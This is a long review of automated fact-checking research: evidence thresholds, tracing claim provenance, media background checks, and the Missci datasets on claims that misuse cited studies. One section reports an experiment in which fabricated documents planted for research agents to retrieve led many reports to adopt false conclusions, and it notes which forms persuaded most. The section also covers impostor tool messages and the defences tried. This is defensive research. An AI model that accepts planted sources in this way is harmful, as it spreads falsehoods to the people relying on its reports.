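Whether an empty search is enough to reject a claim depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a true claim is k times as bad as failing to reject a false one. Rejecting is then the better choice only if the probability that the claim is true is below 1 / (1 + k). With k = 9 the threshold is 0.10, so a claim at 0.05 should be rejected and one at 0.28 should get NEI. With k = 2 the threshold is 0.33, so a system that starts from p = 0.3 would reject the claim without searching, simply because most claims are false.

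A high k makes sense for the school rumour, since parents may act on the answer, and for early reports of wrongdoing, which often have a single source at first. But if a checker is too cautious, false claims keep circulating and the user learns nothing from the check. DeVerna and colleagues found that models typically answered NEI for fewer than 10% of political claims, but nearly twice as often for those that PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", its label for the most ridiculous falsehoods. Presumably few documents discuss claims that absurd. A checker with a strict rule about empty searches would therefore fail to reject some of the worst claims.

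Explicit permission to abstain does help with the opposite mistake. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) tested it on 195 short videos, 30% of which had insufficient evidence for a verdict. Their method adds evidence piece by piece until the model judges it sufficient, and answers "insufficient" if the evidence runs out. It recognised nearly twice as many of the insufficient cases as the same search did when forced to choose a verdict. But Chen and colleagues left out videos for which they could not reasonably expect to find any evidence, so the test is weak evidence about searches that return nothing.

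A single NEI label hides differences that matter to anyone acting on it. For the Obama rumour, a useful answer would be that a real ruling would have left a court record and a news report, and neither exists. For the school, it would be that nobody has reported a closure yet and it is too early to expect a report. If the system found evidence but a validation rule overturned its verdict, a human checker should see the evidence and the original verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues got all this information from files their system saved while running.

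## Finding where a claim came from and judging that source

When a search turns up nothing for or against a claim, a checker can look for the claim's origin. Using that origin against the claim requires a guarantee that the claim came from there, and Glockner and colleagues argued that the claim's wording rarely provides one. The surrounding post often contains better clues.

A link is the most direct clue to a claim's source, because the claimant has named a source, although people also link to pages they haven't read. If the claim quotes a speaker, a checker can look for a recording or transcript. Earlier versions of a claim can show where a caveat was dropped, as with the shark estimate, but the earliest copy a search finds may not be the first. Dates are mostly useful for ruling sources out, because a document published after the claim can't be its source, but one published earlier may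 be unrelated. A reused picture is the strongest evidence of a connection, since two copies of one photograph have a common origin even if their captions differ.

An unusual number can also link a claim to its source, but common numbers appear in too many sources to do this reliably. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, tested a checker that looked only for a matching value. It wrongly accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from a different source or had no traceable source. Scoring the context around each number as well raised precision from 0.77 to 0.92, but the checker then recognised only 60% of the traceable numbers.

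### The torchlight march in Groningen

The Dutch protest video shows how these clues work together. One tweet carried it with the caption "The Netherlands erupts tonight to stop COVID law" and had more than 2,160 retweets when Reuters' *Video shows protest in Netherlands over gas extraction, not COVID-19 restrictions* (2022) appeared. Between them, Reuters and Atienza established the following:

1. **The same footage had another caption.** Atienza's reverse image search led to a Twitter account that had posted the video. This links the two posts without assuming that either caption is true.
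2. **The other caption pointed to Groningen.** Its hashtags included the Dutch word for a torchlight procession and a call for respect for Groningen. That suggests a place and a kind of event, but only on the word of whoever posted it.
3. **The post dated from 15 January 2022.** Nobody can have filmed the video later than that. They could have filmed it earlier, because people also repost old footage.
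4. **A local news outlet had similar footage.** It uploaded a video the same day of people carrying torches at night in Groningen. The place and date no longer depend on one Twitter user.
5. **The march was about gas.** Torches don't show what marchers want. But a group that campaigns for people affected by gas extraction had announced a protest for that day, and Reuters reported that more than 10,000 people marched over a government decision to nearly double gas production in the province.
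6. **The COVID-19 protest was a different event.** Thousands of people did demonstrate against the restrictions, but in Amsterdam, on 16 January and in daylight.

The image search links the posts, and the other steps determine which caption is right. They show that the march wasn't about the COVID-19 rules, but not that nobody in Groningen objected to those rules. Atienza's verdict was "misleading" and Reuters' was "miscaptioned".

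One clue, such as a photo's publication date, is sometimes enough to refute a claim. Full Fact's *Picture of tractors in the Netherlands has nothing to do with Canada* deals with a photo of a blocked road that supposedly showed Dutch farmers following the example of Canada's protests against vaccine mandates. A German newspaper had published the photo in December 2019, before the pandemic. In Groningen, the two protests were only a day apart, and a checker needed evidence of what each was about.

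An image match also applies only to that image. The News Literacy Project found a still photo of the gas protests circulating with the same false story. A system that had already traced the video would have had to trace the photo separately or recognise that it showed the same scene.

### Software that looks for the origin

Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, proposed that software draw a provenance graph for each claim. Each node pairs a source with a statement it made. An arrow from one node to another means that the earlier statement influenced the later one, and its label shows whether the later source copied the earlier statement, paraphrased it, drew a conclusion from it or reacted to it.

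One example is the claim that Facebook would soon charge its users. Snopes traced it to National Report, a fake news site that published an invented story in September 2014 about a monthly fee of $2.99. Other sites repeated the story, and a search for the claim returns many of these repetitions. The graph is meant to lead back through them to National Report.

To find who made a claim, one system searches for sentences that resemble it and reads the surrounding text. It lists every person or organisation that does something in the passage, then uses a language model to judge whether the passage implies that each one made the claim. On 535 documents in which annotators had marked who held which opinion, the best version reached an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.40 for a model that marked the source's name directly. Its precision was 0.72, so more than a quarter of the sources it named were wrong.

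The graph also helps avoid counting the same source more than once. If ten articles repeat one hoax, a system that counts each article as a vote will count ten votes for it. Zhang and colleagues counted only the sources at the start of the graph. For the shark claim, the Telegraph, Euronews and other outlets would then count as one source, Shark Allies. This method gave more accurate verdicts than counting articles on 495 questions that FactCheck.org had answered. They removed FactCheck.org's own pages from the search results but describe no filter for other fact-checks, so leaked evidence may have contributed to those verdicts.

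The experiments tested whether the software could tell who said something and whether the result helped with verdicts. They didn't test whether the arrows were right, which a source guarantee would require. An arrow between two similar statements could be wrong because both may come from a third that the search missed. Zhang and colleagues write that "we have not solved the claim provenance problem". They published a second paper in 2021, on inferring which sources an article is based on, but Glockner and colleagues still called the subject understudied a year later.

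### Claims that rest on a picture

Tracing is easier to study in claims with pictures, because checking them depends on it so much. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 352 test claims, each with text and one or more images. The fact-checkers had used reverse image search for 67% of them. A system therefore has to find pages that contain the same picture, even if they share no words with the claim. The original Groningen tweet, for example, didn't mention COVID-19.

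Systems had to submit a verdict, a justification and up to ten pieces of evidence. As in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, a correct verdict earned credit only with adequate evidence, which here meant recovering roughly 30% of what the annotators had collected. If the annotators' evidence included an image, a language model also had to rate the system's image at least 8 out of 10 for similarity to it.

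| System | Main model | Score on all claims | Score on "not enough evidence" claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 0.19 |

HUMANE beat ADA-AGGR by three claims. AIC CTU, which won the 2025 competition on text claims, came third of six. The last column covers only about 21 claims, so the differences between systems mean little there, but all of them did badly. The best systems can apparently check many picture claims but still fail to recognise when the evidence is insufficient.

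Some failures were technical. Some of the web pages the organisers supplied had no useful text because the sites required a login or the software had saved only menus and cookie notices. HUMANE reloaded the pages with a program that controls a real browser and got 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the images. AIC CTU added a second image search engine because a single one sometimes found no pages.

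In another respect the task was easier than real checking. The organisers built the collection partly with search queries based on the annotators' own questions and answers, and added the pages the annotators had cited, which nobody can do for a new picture. The main results are broken down by claim type and verdict, not by method, so they don't show how often a system traced an image to its origin.

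The automatic evidence scores are rough too. Participants rated how well a system's evidence covered the annotators' evidence, and their ratings correlated at 0.50 with each other but only 0.31 with the automatic score. For HUMANE, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.06, probably because HUMANE submitted only text, which the raters often found sufficient and the automatic score penalised. The human ratings still put the teams in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

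Memorization probably doesn't explain HUMANE's result. It scored 0.73 on the 22 claims from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends, and 0.53 on the older ones. Twenty-two claims is a small sample, and Cao and colleagues suspect the newer claims scored higher because evidence about recent events is easier to find.

### Background checks on the source

Once a checker has traced a claim to a website, it needs to determine what kind of website it is. A satire notice is enough to answer that, but most unreliable outlets don't have one. In 2024 Michael Schlichtkrull proposed that language models write media background checks, which are short descriptions of an outlet's history, ownership, politics, editorial practices and record with fact-checkers, with links to the evidence. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) includes one for Rebel News, a conservative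 site. It names the founders and sources of income, and lists claims about vaccines that fact-checkers had rejected.

MediaRef is a collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, which lets researchers test source checks without paying for live search. A model first writes down what it learned about an outlet in training, then revises the text as it reads passages from the collection.

To measure the quality of generated background checks, Nichols and colleagues compared them with checks written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, an American organisation that rates media outlets. A language model split each volunteer's text into single facts. Fact recall is the share of these facts that the generated text agrees with, and the error rate is the share it contradicts.

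The results were poor. GPT-4o-mini had the highest recall, 29.9% with the documents and 28.3% without them. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors. The documents raised its recall from 24.8% to 27.8%, but its error rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and its texts doubled in length. Seven of the eight models gained from the documents, none by much more than three points. Recall here measures how far a model agrees with one organisation about what matters, so low recall isn't always a fault. A generated text may contain useful facts that the volunteer left out.

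These figures don't show whether background checks improve verdicts. Nichols and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues that put the checks into fact-checking systems, but it examined the effect qualitatively. In principle, a system can use a background check to judge how much a report should change the probability that a claim is true. Suppose that probability starts at 0.30, and an outlet would carry the story half the time if it were true and a quarter of the time if it were false. The report then raises the probability to 0.46. If the outlet would carry the story equally often either way, the probability stays at 0.30.

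That calculation is also relevant to the main objection to judging outlets by reputation, which is that a system may reject true reports. An outlet with a bad record is sometimes first with a real story. A small local paper may be the only outlet to report that a school has closed, yet have no record because no fact-checker has ever looked at it. A good reputation can also mislead, as it did in the coverage of the shark estimate.

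A source's bad reputation should make its report count for less, but not count against the claim. If the claim had a probability of 0.30 before the report, a worthless source leaves it there, and the system should search further or return "not enough information". Rejecting the claim requires more evidence, such as proof that the site made the story up. This approach works for a system that weighs evidence, but many systems discard outlets whose reputation falls below some threshold. RealTiCheck's macro-F1 improved when it used only mainstream news, so such filters can help on average, but the average doesn't show how many true reports from small outlets they discard. A written background check at least lets a person see why the system distrusted a source and disagree.

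### Documents that imitate a good source

A source's reputation doesn't help if a system is wrong about who wrote a document. Du and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding fabricated documents to a fact-checking system's collection lowered its accuracy. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested the same weakness in research agents, which search many times and write a long report. For each of 100 questions, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and placed them where the agents could retrieve them, without publishing anything online.

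Without these documents, no agent reached the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it across two open-source agents, each run on three models. More documents made little difference for these agents, but Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Some of the false conclusions concerned a method or event that doesn't exist, so an agent might find nothing that contradicts them. The experiment doesn't show how often agents come across such documents on the open web.

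Documents that looked like research papers misled the open-source agents in 61% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. Documents were also more persuasive when they appeared to have institutional authority. The agents were therefore already judging sources by their appearance.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why appearance can't be enough to identify a source. The paper deals with messages that claim to come from a trusted tool, but its argument applies more widely. If an impostor can write exactly what the trusted source would write, only a check outside the text can tell them apart. For messages, that check can be a cryptographic tag the impostor can't forge. For a news story, a checker can look for the story on the outlet's own website, which would have exposed the video that Meta AI attributed to Le Point.

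Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all identified as misleading. During a long task, those three models accepted false conclusions that they had rejected when their only task was to check a document.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents. Without them, it had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing the agent to look for independent confirmation lowered that rate to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences brought one model down to 15% but left another at 62%, slightly worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection, including the misleading documents, and may have accepted them as confirmation.

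## Reconstructing how a claim misuses the study it cites

A false claim can cite a real study by competent scientists. Checking the source's credibility won't expose such a claim, but a checker can test the reasoning from the study to the claim without a document that contradicts it. Gurevych's 2025 lecture *Facts n’ Fiction* uses the example "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19". At first no evidence contradicted this claim, but people cited a 2005 study for it. That citation provides the source guarantee, and anyone could read the study on the day the claim appeared.

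Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed a model of how claims misuse the studies they cite and built a dataset, Missci, to test whether language models can explain the error.

### The premises an argument leaves out

The model treats a false claim as the conclusion of an argument with something missing. The argument starts from an accurate premise, which is a true finding in the cited study. Other content of the same study, the publication context, shows that the claim doesn't follow from that finding. The distance between what the study shows and what the claim says it shows is a reasoning gap. To cross it, a reader has to add a fallacious premise, an unstated false assumption. With A for the accurate premise, F₁ to Fₙ for the fallacious premises and C for the claim:

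A ⇏ C

A + F₁ + … + Fₙ ⇒ C

The arrow means "strongly supports" rather than "proves", since a single study rarely proves anything. A checker refutes the argument by stating its hidden premises and showing that the study gives no reason to accept them. Every gap needs its own premise, so showing this for one premise is enough.

Some arguments also depend on a true fact from outside the study. The claim "Cucumber kills lung cancer cells" is based on a finding that a compound called cucurbitacin B promoted the death of lung tumour cells. To connect the two, a reader has to know that cucumbers contain the compound.

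The reconstructed premises may not be what the claimant was thinking. Someone who only skimmed the study might not know that it used cell cultures, and so would have made no assumption about that. Glockner and colleagues therefore ask which assumptions a person would need to reach the claim after considering everything relevant in the study, which a checker can answer without guessing what the claimant thought.

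### The hydroxychloroquine claim, gap by gap

The study in Gurevych's example is *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread*, by Vincent, Bergeron and colleagues (2005). They infected primate cells in the laboratory with SARS-CoV-1, the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, then added the malaria drug chloroquine at different concentrations. Low concentrations cut infection by about half and high ones by 90% to 94%. The researchers wrote that the results suggested a benefit for both prevention and treatment, and that the next step would be tests in animals.

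The accurate premise is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. Three gaps separate it from the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19:

| Publication context | Premise needed to cross the gap | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| The experiments used cell cultures | The results apply to humans because the human body consists of cells | Fallacy of composition |
| The virus was SARS-CoV-1 | SARS-CoV-1 and SARS-CoV-2 are both coronaviruses, so the same treatment works for both | False equivalence |
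| The drug was chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect as chloroquine | False equivalence |

The first two rows are from the original example, and Glockner and colleagues added the third in their 2025 paper. Stating the premises makes them easier to test. If success in a cell culture were enough, ammonium chloride would also be a treatment for SARS, since it reduced infection by 93% to 99% in the same experiments.

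The list leaves out at least one gap. Vincent and colleagues added the drug immediately after infection or up to five hours later, and the later they added it, the more they needed for the same effect, whereas a cure has to work in people who have been infected for days. Glockner and colleagues accept that their reconstructions are incomplete. They included only the errors that professional fact-checkers had pointed out, partly to avoid treating every small mismatch as a fallacy.

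### Nine classes of fallacy

Each fallacious premise in Missci has one of nine labels. The counts below combine the figures that *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) gives for the two parts of the dataset.

| Fallacy class | What the reader has to assume | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy of exclusion | Findings in the study that count against the claim can be ignored | 150 |
| False equivalence | Two things that share a feature behave alike | 99 |
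| Causal oversimplification | Things that occur together are cause and effect, or an outcome has a single cause | 87 |
| Ambiguity | A word means the same in the study and the claim, although it doesn't | 51 |
| Biased sample | An unrepresentative group stands for the whole population | 47 |
| Fallacy of composition | What is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse | 40 |
| Hasty generalisation | A few observations are enough for a general conclusion | 38 |
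| False dilemma | Only two options exist, or two options exclude each other | 27 |
| Impossible expectations | Something imperfect is worthless | 11 |

The list leaves out personal attacks, appeals to emotion and other tricks that don't concern the step from evidence to conclusion.

Sometimes either of two premises can lead from a study's finding to the claim that misuses it. One study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits DNA repair, and people concluded that COVID-19 vaccines do so too. A reader can reach that conclusion by failing to distinguish the virus's spike protein from the one that vaccination produces, which is ambiguity, or by noticing the difference and assuming that both proteins behave alike, which is false equivalence. Glockner and colleagues call such fallacies interchangeable and accept either label as correct, because the argument needs only one of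 them.

The most common label is also the least informative, because every publication context undermines the claim in some way and a checker could always say that the claimant excluded it. Glockner and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a more specific label where one fitted. None fits, for example, the claim that spike proteins from RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels. The study it misrepresented concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage, so nobody can draw the claim from the study without ignoring that conclusion.

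### How Glockner and colleagues built the dataset

They started with 527 articles from HealthFeedback, a site that works with scientists to review health claims, and left out articles about accurate claims. These articles contained 8,695 links to scientific publishers, public bodies and similar sites. Annotators read the articles and found 208 links, in 150 articles, that led to a study the claim had misrepresented.

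Some of these links led to the same study, and merging the duplicates left 193 arguments. Annotators could not reconstruct seven of them, and Glockner and colleagues dropped two more at the final check, so the finished dataset has 184. Their 2025 paper says Missci has 208 claims, but 208 is the number of links before merging.

The 184 arguments contain 435 reasoning gaps, between one and five in each. Most concern COVID-19. Counting interchangeable fallacies separately gives 550 labelled premises.

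Two or three master's students reconstructed each argument independently, and the most experienced of them then merged the versions. For the 253 gaps that at least two students had found, their agreement on the fallacy class was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Earlier fallacy datasets had similar values. In the 70 arguments that three students had reconstructed, each student found on average 72.5% of the gaps in the merged version.

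The students worked from the HealthFeedback articles and didn't have to read the studies, so the accurate premises and publication contexts are short paraphrases of what a professional fact-checker wrote. In the example above, a model receives the sentence "The study used cell cultures for their experiments". The fact-checker had already found that fact and recognised that it matters, so the model doesn't have to.

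### What GPT-4 could explain

Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 70B, leading models of 2023, on 154 of the arguments. For each gap, a model received the claim, the accurate premise and the publication context, and had to write the fallacious premise and name its class. It could give several ranked answers. In a separate, easier test, the model also received the fallacious premise and only had to name its class.

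| Measure | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer names a correct class for the gap | 31.7% | 22.3% | 13.1% |
| At least one such success in the argument | 57.1% | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Correct class when the premise is supplied | 77.1% | 64.5% | 11% |

The second row is higher than the first mainly because GPT-4 has several chances to succeed on each argument. The test arguments have 2.36 gaps on average. If GPT-4 had an independent 31.7% chance of success at each gap, it would succeed on at least one gap in about 59% of arguments, close to the 57.1% it achieved. One success counts because exposing one fallacy is enough to reject the argument, but a reader would still not learn about the other gaps.

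GPT-4's result per argument rose to 89% when Glockner and colleagues accepted a correct class anywhere in its first six answers. But there are only nine classes, so picking six different ones at random for each gap would succeed in at least 89% of arguments with two gaps.

A third figure is much more favourable. Glockner and colleagues read 240 of the models' premises without knowing which model had written them, and judged whether each would bridge the gap between the study and the claim. They judged that 86.7% of GPT-4's premises would do so when its prompt described each fallacy by its logical form, such as "A is part of B. A has property X. Therefore, B has property X." LLaMA 2's best result was 23.3%.

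The 86.7% is an estimate. Half of the premises in the sample had come with a correct class and half with a wrong one, so Glockner and colleagues weighted the two halves by how often each occurred in the full test. GPT-4's premise would cross the gap in 26 of the 30 cases with a correct class and 25 of the 30 with a wrong one, and with this prompt it had named a correct class 29.2% of the time:

0.292 × 26/30 + 0.708 × 25/30 = 84.3%

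The published 86.7% is apparently slightly miscalculated, but this doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-4 could usually describe what was wrong with the argument but often labeled the error differently from the annotators. The premise was usable and the class right for that premise in only about half of all cases. The 31.7% is therefore too low as an estimate of the share of errors GPT-4 could explain, at least when a person has already picked out the relevant facts.

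Software does a poor job of replacing these human judgements. Glockner and colleagues tried four automatic measures of how closely a model's premise resembled the annotators' premise. The best correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings. On one of the four, GPT-4 scored lower than a program that just repeated the claim.

### Training smaller models, and tests in 2026

Poliakov and Shvai tried to teach small models to name fallacies by training them on artificial examples. For each of the 30 Missci arguments outside the test set, their program retrieved passages from the misrepresented study and prompted GPT-5 to write more fallacious premises based on those passages. They then used a laptop to train several models on the results.

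The training raised macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.71 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 0.55 to 0.72 for Mistral Small 3.2, the best of the group. The content of the examples seems to have mattered, because another model got slightly worse when Poliakov and Shvai replaced the invented text with meaningless filler. They write that several of their models beat GPT-4, but the GPT-4 score they list, 0.649, comes from one particular prompt. GPT-4's best score on the same task was 0.682, which makes the lead about half as large.

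In this easier test, the model receives the fallacious premise and only has to name the fallacy. A system that checks a new claim has to find that premise itself. The training also raised LLaMA 2 13B's F1 on the fallacy of exclusion from 0.11 to 0.95 but made the model worse at false equivalence, which appears twice in the hydroxychloroquine argument.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026), Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou examined whether newer models reject a claim for the same reasons as experts. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 of the false claims along with the full text of the studies. When a model rejected a claim, GPT-5 split that model's explanation into separate lines of reasoning, one for each type of fallacy. A line matched the HealthFeedback review if it had the same fallacy class and roughly the same content. If it didn't, Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether it was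 true to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it.

| Model | Lines of reasoning | Matched the experts | Matched or otherwise valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% |

As with GPT-4 in 2024, few explanations matched the reference answer, but many were usable. For one claim about hydroxychloroquine, the experts identified only a hasty generalisation. The model identified it too, and added a valid point about evidence the claim had left out.

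These percentages cover only the claims that a model rejected, not the false claims it accepted. The 80% to 87% in the last column may also be somewhat too high, because the three models themselves judged relevance and sufficiency, and a researcher who knew which model had written each explanation judged whether it represented the study accurately. HealthFeedback's reviews are public, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5's match rate was higher, at 65%, on ten claims from 2025 and 2026. That gives no sign that its match rate depends on memory, but ten claims is a very small sample.

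### Disagreement about what counts as a fallacy

An agreement of 0.52 between annotators suggests that fallacy labels are partly a matter of opinion. *Follow My Lead* (2025), which tested models on a different fallacy dataset, also reports that several definitions may legitimately fit the same statement. In Ghafoor and colleagues' study, any two models also agreed only moderately on the class, scoring 0.43 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a scale similar to the one used for the annotators.

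Glockner and colleagues respond by accepting interchangeable labels and asking for the premise in words. They argue that a fallacy has a clear class only once somebody has written out the premise. This is a good answer to the labeling problem, because somebody who wants to know whether hydroxychloroquine works needs to hear that the study tested a different drug on cells, not the term "fallacy of composition". Disputed labels mainly make the scores harder to interpret.

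A harder objection to answer is that the reasoning may not be fallacious at all. Glockner and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci for the view that fallacy theory has limited use for real arguments. Generalising from particular observations is a normal part of reasoning, and doctors do it whenever they treat a patient who wasn't in the trial. The inference "this worked in a sample, so it will work in others" can be good or bad, depending on the sample. Glockner and colleagues concede that the line between good and bad inferences isn't always clear.

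Missci can't show whether a model can draw that line, because every claim in it is false and the prompt instructs the model to find a fallacy. Glockner and colleagues say that a practical system would first have to decide whether there is a fallacy, and they advise against using the tested models directly in the real world. In their later experiments, models also reported fallacies in most true claims, which supports this caution.

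### Flawed studies and claims without a citation

The method assumes that the study is sound. If it isn't, a claim can follow from its source and still be false. Glockner and colleagues asked their annotators to record any doubts that HealthFeedback had raised about the studies, and at least one annotator did so for 61 of the 184 arguments. HealthFeedback had criticised the study in 39 cases, and in 28 it had described the study as a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by other scientists. Two studies had been retracted.

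They reply that this count is deliberately cautious. A single annotator's mark was enough to add a study to it, journals had since accepted 16 of the 28 preprints, and criticism doesn't make a study worthless. They add that people can misrepresent a weak study as easily as a good one. They concede that checking a claim against its cited source is "necessary but insufficient", and that a checker also needs other sources and expert advice. Before analysing the reasoning, a system could at least look up whether a journal has retracted the study.

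Many claims cite no study. Annotators found a misrepresented publication in 150 of the 527 HealthFeedback articles, or 28%. They will have missed a few, because one annotator working alone found only about 78% of the links that a pair found. But HealthFeedback specialises in scientific claims, so the share is probably lower among the political claims and rumours that most fact-checkers check. Missci also leaves out claims that combine several studies.

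Glockner and colleagues accept this limit but note that a claimant who offers no evidence is evading the burden of proof, which is a fallacy too. That doesn't help much, because most true statements on social media also lack a citation. For claims like the one about the sharks, the checker first has to find the source.

The method could also be useful outside medicine, where people cite research. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) examines a wiki by incels, men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners. Peer-reviewed journal articles make up 68% of the wiki's sources. In one section, the wiki's authors describe the papers' results accurately and then draw speculative conclusions that suit their ideology. Checking whether those conclusions follow from the papers would reveal many problems that a search for factual errors in the summaries would miss.

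### When a badly argued claim is true

The chloroquine study also shows how a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose somebody in early 2020 had cited it to claim that chloroquine would also stop the new coronavirus in the same type of cell. That claim relies on a false equivalence between the two viruses, so a system that followed the Missci model would have flagged it, even though it was correct. According to *Inhibitors of endosomal acidification suppress SARS-CoV-2 replication and relieve viral pneumonia*, several laboratories found that chloroquine inhibits SARS-CoV-2 in those cells. The conflicting results came from human cell lines, including lung cells, so the more serious error was to assume that results in the primate cells would predict the drug's effect in people.

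The word "false" in the definition of a fallacious premise is therefore too strong for some cases. The 2005 study didn't give sufficient reason to think that the two viruses would respond alike, but in this respect they did. A model that reads only the study can't tell whether an unsupported premise is false or whether later research will confirm it.

Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty premise weakens a conclusion without necessarily making it false. In the Missci tests, they didn't ask the models for a verdict on the claim. Because any such system will make mistakes, they wanted it to explain the mismatch between study and claim and leave the decision to the user, ideally someone with expertise in the subject. If a developer does want a verdict, this method can justify only "the cited study does not support this." A verdict of "refuted" requires either global counter-evidence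 or a rule like PolitiFact's about the burden of proof.

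## Checking cited evidence in its original text

In the Missci tests, models received one plain sentence saying that the chloroquine study had used cell cultures. The matching passage in the study itself is much less direct. It describes infecting "Vero E6 cells", adding "fresh medium" and measuring virus antigens by immunofluorescence. A reader has to know that Vero E6 is a line of monkey cells grown in laboratory dishes, and then see why that matters for a claim about curing people.

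To test models on text like this, Glockner and colleagues built MissciPlus (2025), which links Missci's paraphrases to passages in the misrepresented studies. They used the 118 arguments whose studies were free to read in full in PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers. Software selected the passages most likely to match, usually at least six per argument, and two biology students judged whether each passage conveyed the same information as each paraphrase. Four arguments had no matching passage, which left 114 arguments and 2,257 annotated links, a count that apparently includes pairs the students judged not to match.

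The students found a passage for 88.6% of the accurate premises but for only 72.0% of the publication contexts, the facts that show why a claim doesn't follow. Some of the facts without a passage may be spread over several passages, appear only in a figure, or become clear only from the study as a whole. A system that examines one passage at a time will tend to miss them.

### Finding the right passages

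A checker who has the whole study must find the passage the claim rests on, find the passages that undermine the claim, and state the fallacy. Glockner and colleagues tested these tasks separately and supplied the correct results of the earlier tasks for the later ones. In real use, a mistake in an early task would carry over into the later ones.

GPT-4 did fairly well at finding the passage a claim rests on. It ranked passages by comparing them two at a time, and put a correct one first in 74.2% of cases. But it ranked only the annotated passages, where a random order would have put a correct one first 36.0% of the time. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, reached 72.9%. Nobody ran the language models on whole studies because of the cost.

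Other methods did search whole studies. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked a correct passage first. It leaves out the software that had preselected passages for the annotators, because the preselection gave it an advantage.

| Method | Passage the claim rests on | Passage that undermines the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Order in the study | 32.0% | 29.8% |
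| Shared words | 38.7% | 61.7% |
| Similar meaning | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Scientific fact-checking models | 31–39% | 33–46% |

The fact-checking models are classifiers trained to predict whether a passage supports or refutes a health claim. They process the claim and passage together, which should help them identify passages that undermine the claim, but counting the words the two share worked better.

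Similarity search can find an undermining passage without recognising the flaw in an argument. When searching for undermining passages, every method also received a passage that the claim rests on, which often contains a reason to doubt the claim too. Similarity search tends to return that passage, and the gap between the methods narrowed when Glockner and colleagues removed such passages from the results. A passage about monkey cells undermines a claim about patients but not a claim about monkey cells, and a similarity score can't represent that difference.

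### Stating the fallacy in scientific text

Glockner and colleagues tested whether models could state the fallacy when given the relevant passages. They kept up to five answers per argument and counted an answer as a match if it named the right fallacy class and its premise addressed the same gap as the annotators' premise. GPT-4 Turbo gave at least one matching answer for 44% to 50% of the arguments, depending on how the prompt described the fallacies, compared with 58% to 62% when it was given the paraphrases. With the passages, it found only 21% to 25% of the individual gaps.

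Glockner and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's drop from paraphrases to real text marginal. That is fair if only the fallacy class has to match, but on the stricter test the share of arguments on which it succeeded fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. Missing passages don't explain this fall, because GPT-4 Turbo still succeeded on 56% to 62% of the arguments when the researchers gave it only the paraphrases that had a matching passage.

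The scores probably understate what GPT-4 Turbo could do. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B decided whether two premises addressed the same gap, and it agreed with human judgements only about 80% of the time. A valid objection that HealthFeedback hadn't raised counted as a failure. Glockner and colleagues also chose the prompt by testing it on Llama 3 8B, so it may not have suited GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-3.5 found a matching fallacy for 36% of arguments when it received the passages in separate prompts and for only 21% when it received them together. Newer models handle long texts better, but it is still worthwhile for developers to test both arrangements.

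### Why the cited study can make a verdict worse

MissciPlus also lets researchers test ordinary fact-checking systems on false claims paired with their misused sources. Glockner and colleagues trained classifiers on three sets of scientific claims, separately and combined. The classifiers were right 82% to 91% of the time on claims similar to those in their training data. On the 84 false claims in the MissciPlus test set, they labeled 37% to 56% as "supported".

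A classifier labelled each passage separately, and the claim counted as supported only if at least one passage was labelled "supported" and none was labelled "refuted". This scoring was lenient because any other result counted as a correct rejection, including "not enough information". The classifiers gave an outright "refuted" verdict to at most 20% of the claims. They mostly labelled a passage "supported" when the claim rested on it, and it made little difference whether the passage also contained the reason to reject the claim.

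Language models had a related problem. Glockner and colleagues asked four of them about the false claims and about 100 true health claims from other datasets, with and without evidence. The table shows the share of claims each model called true.

| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, misused passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
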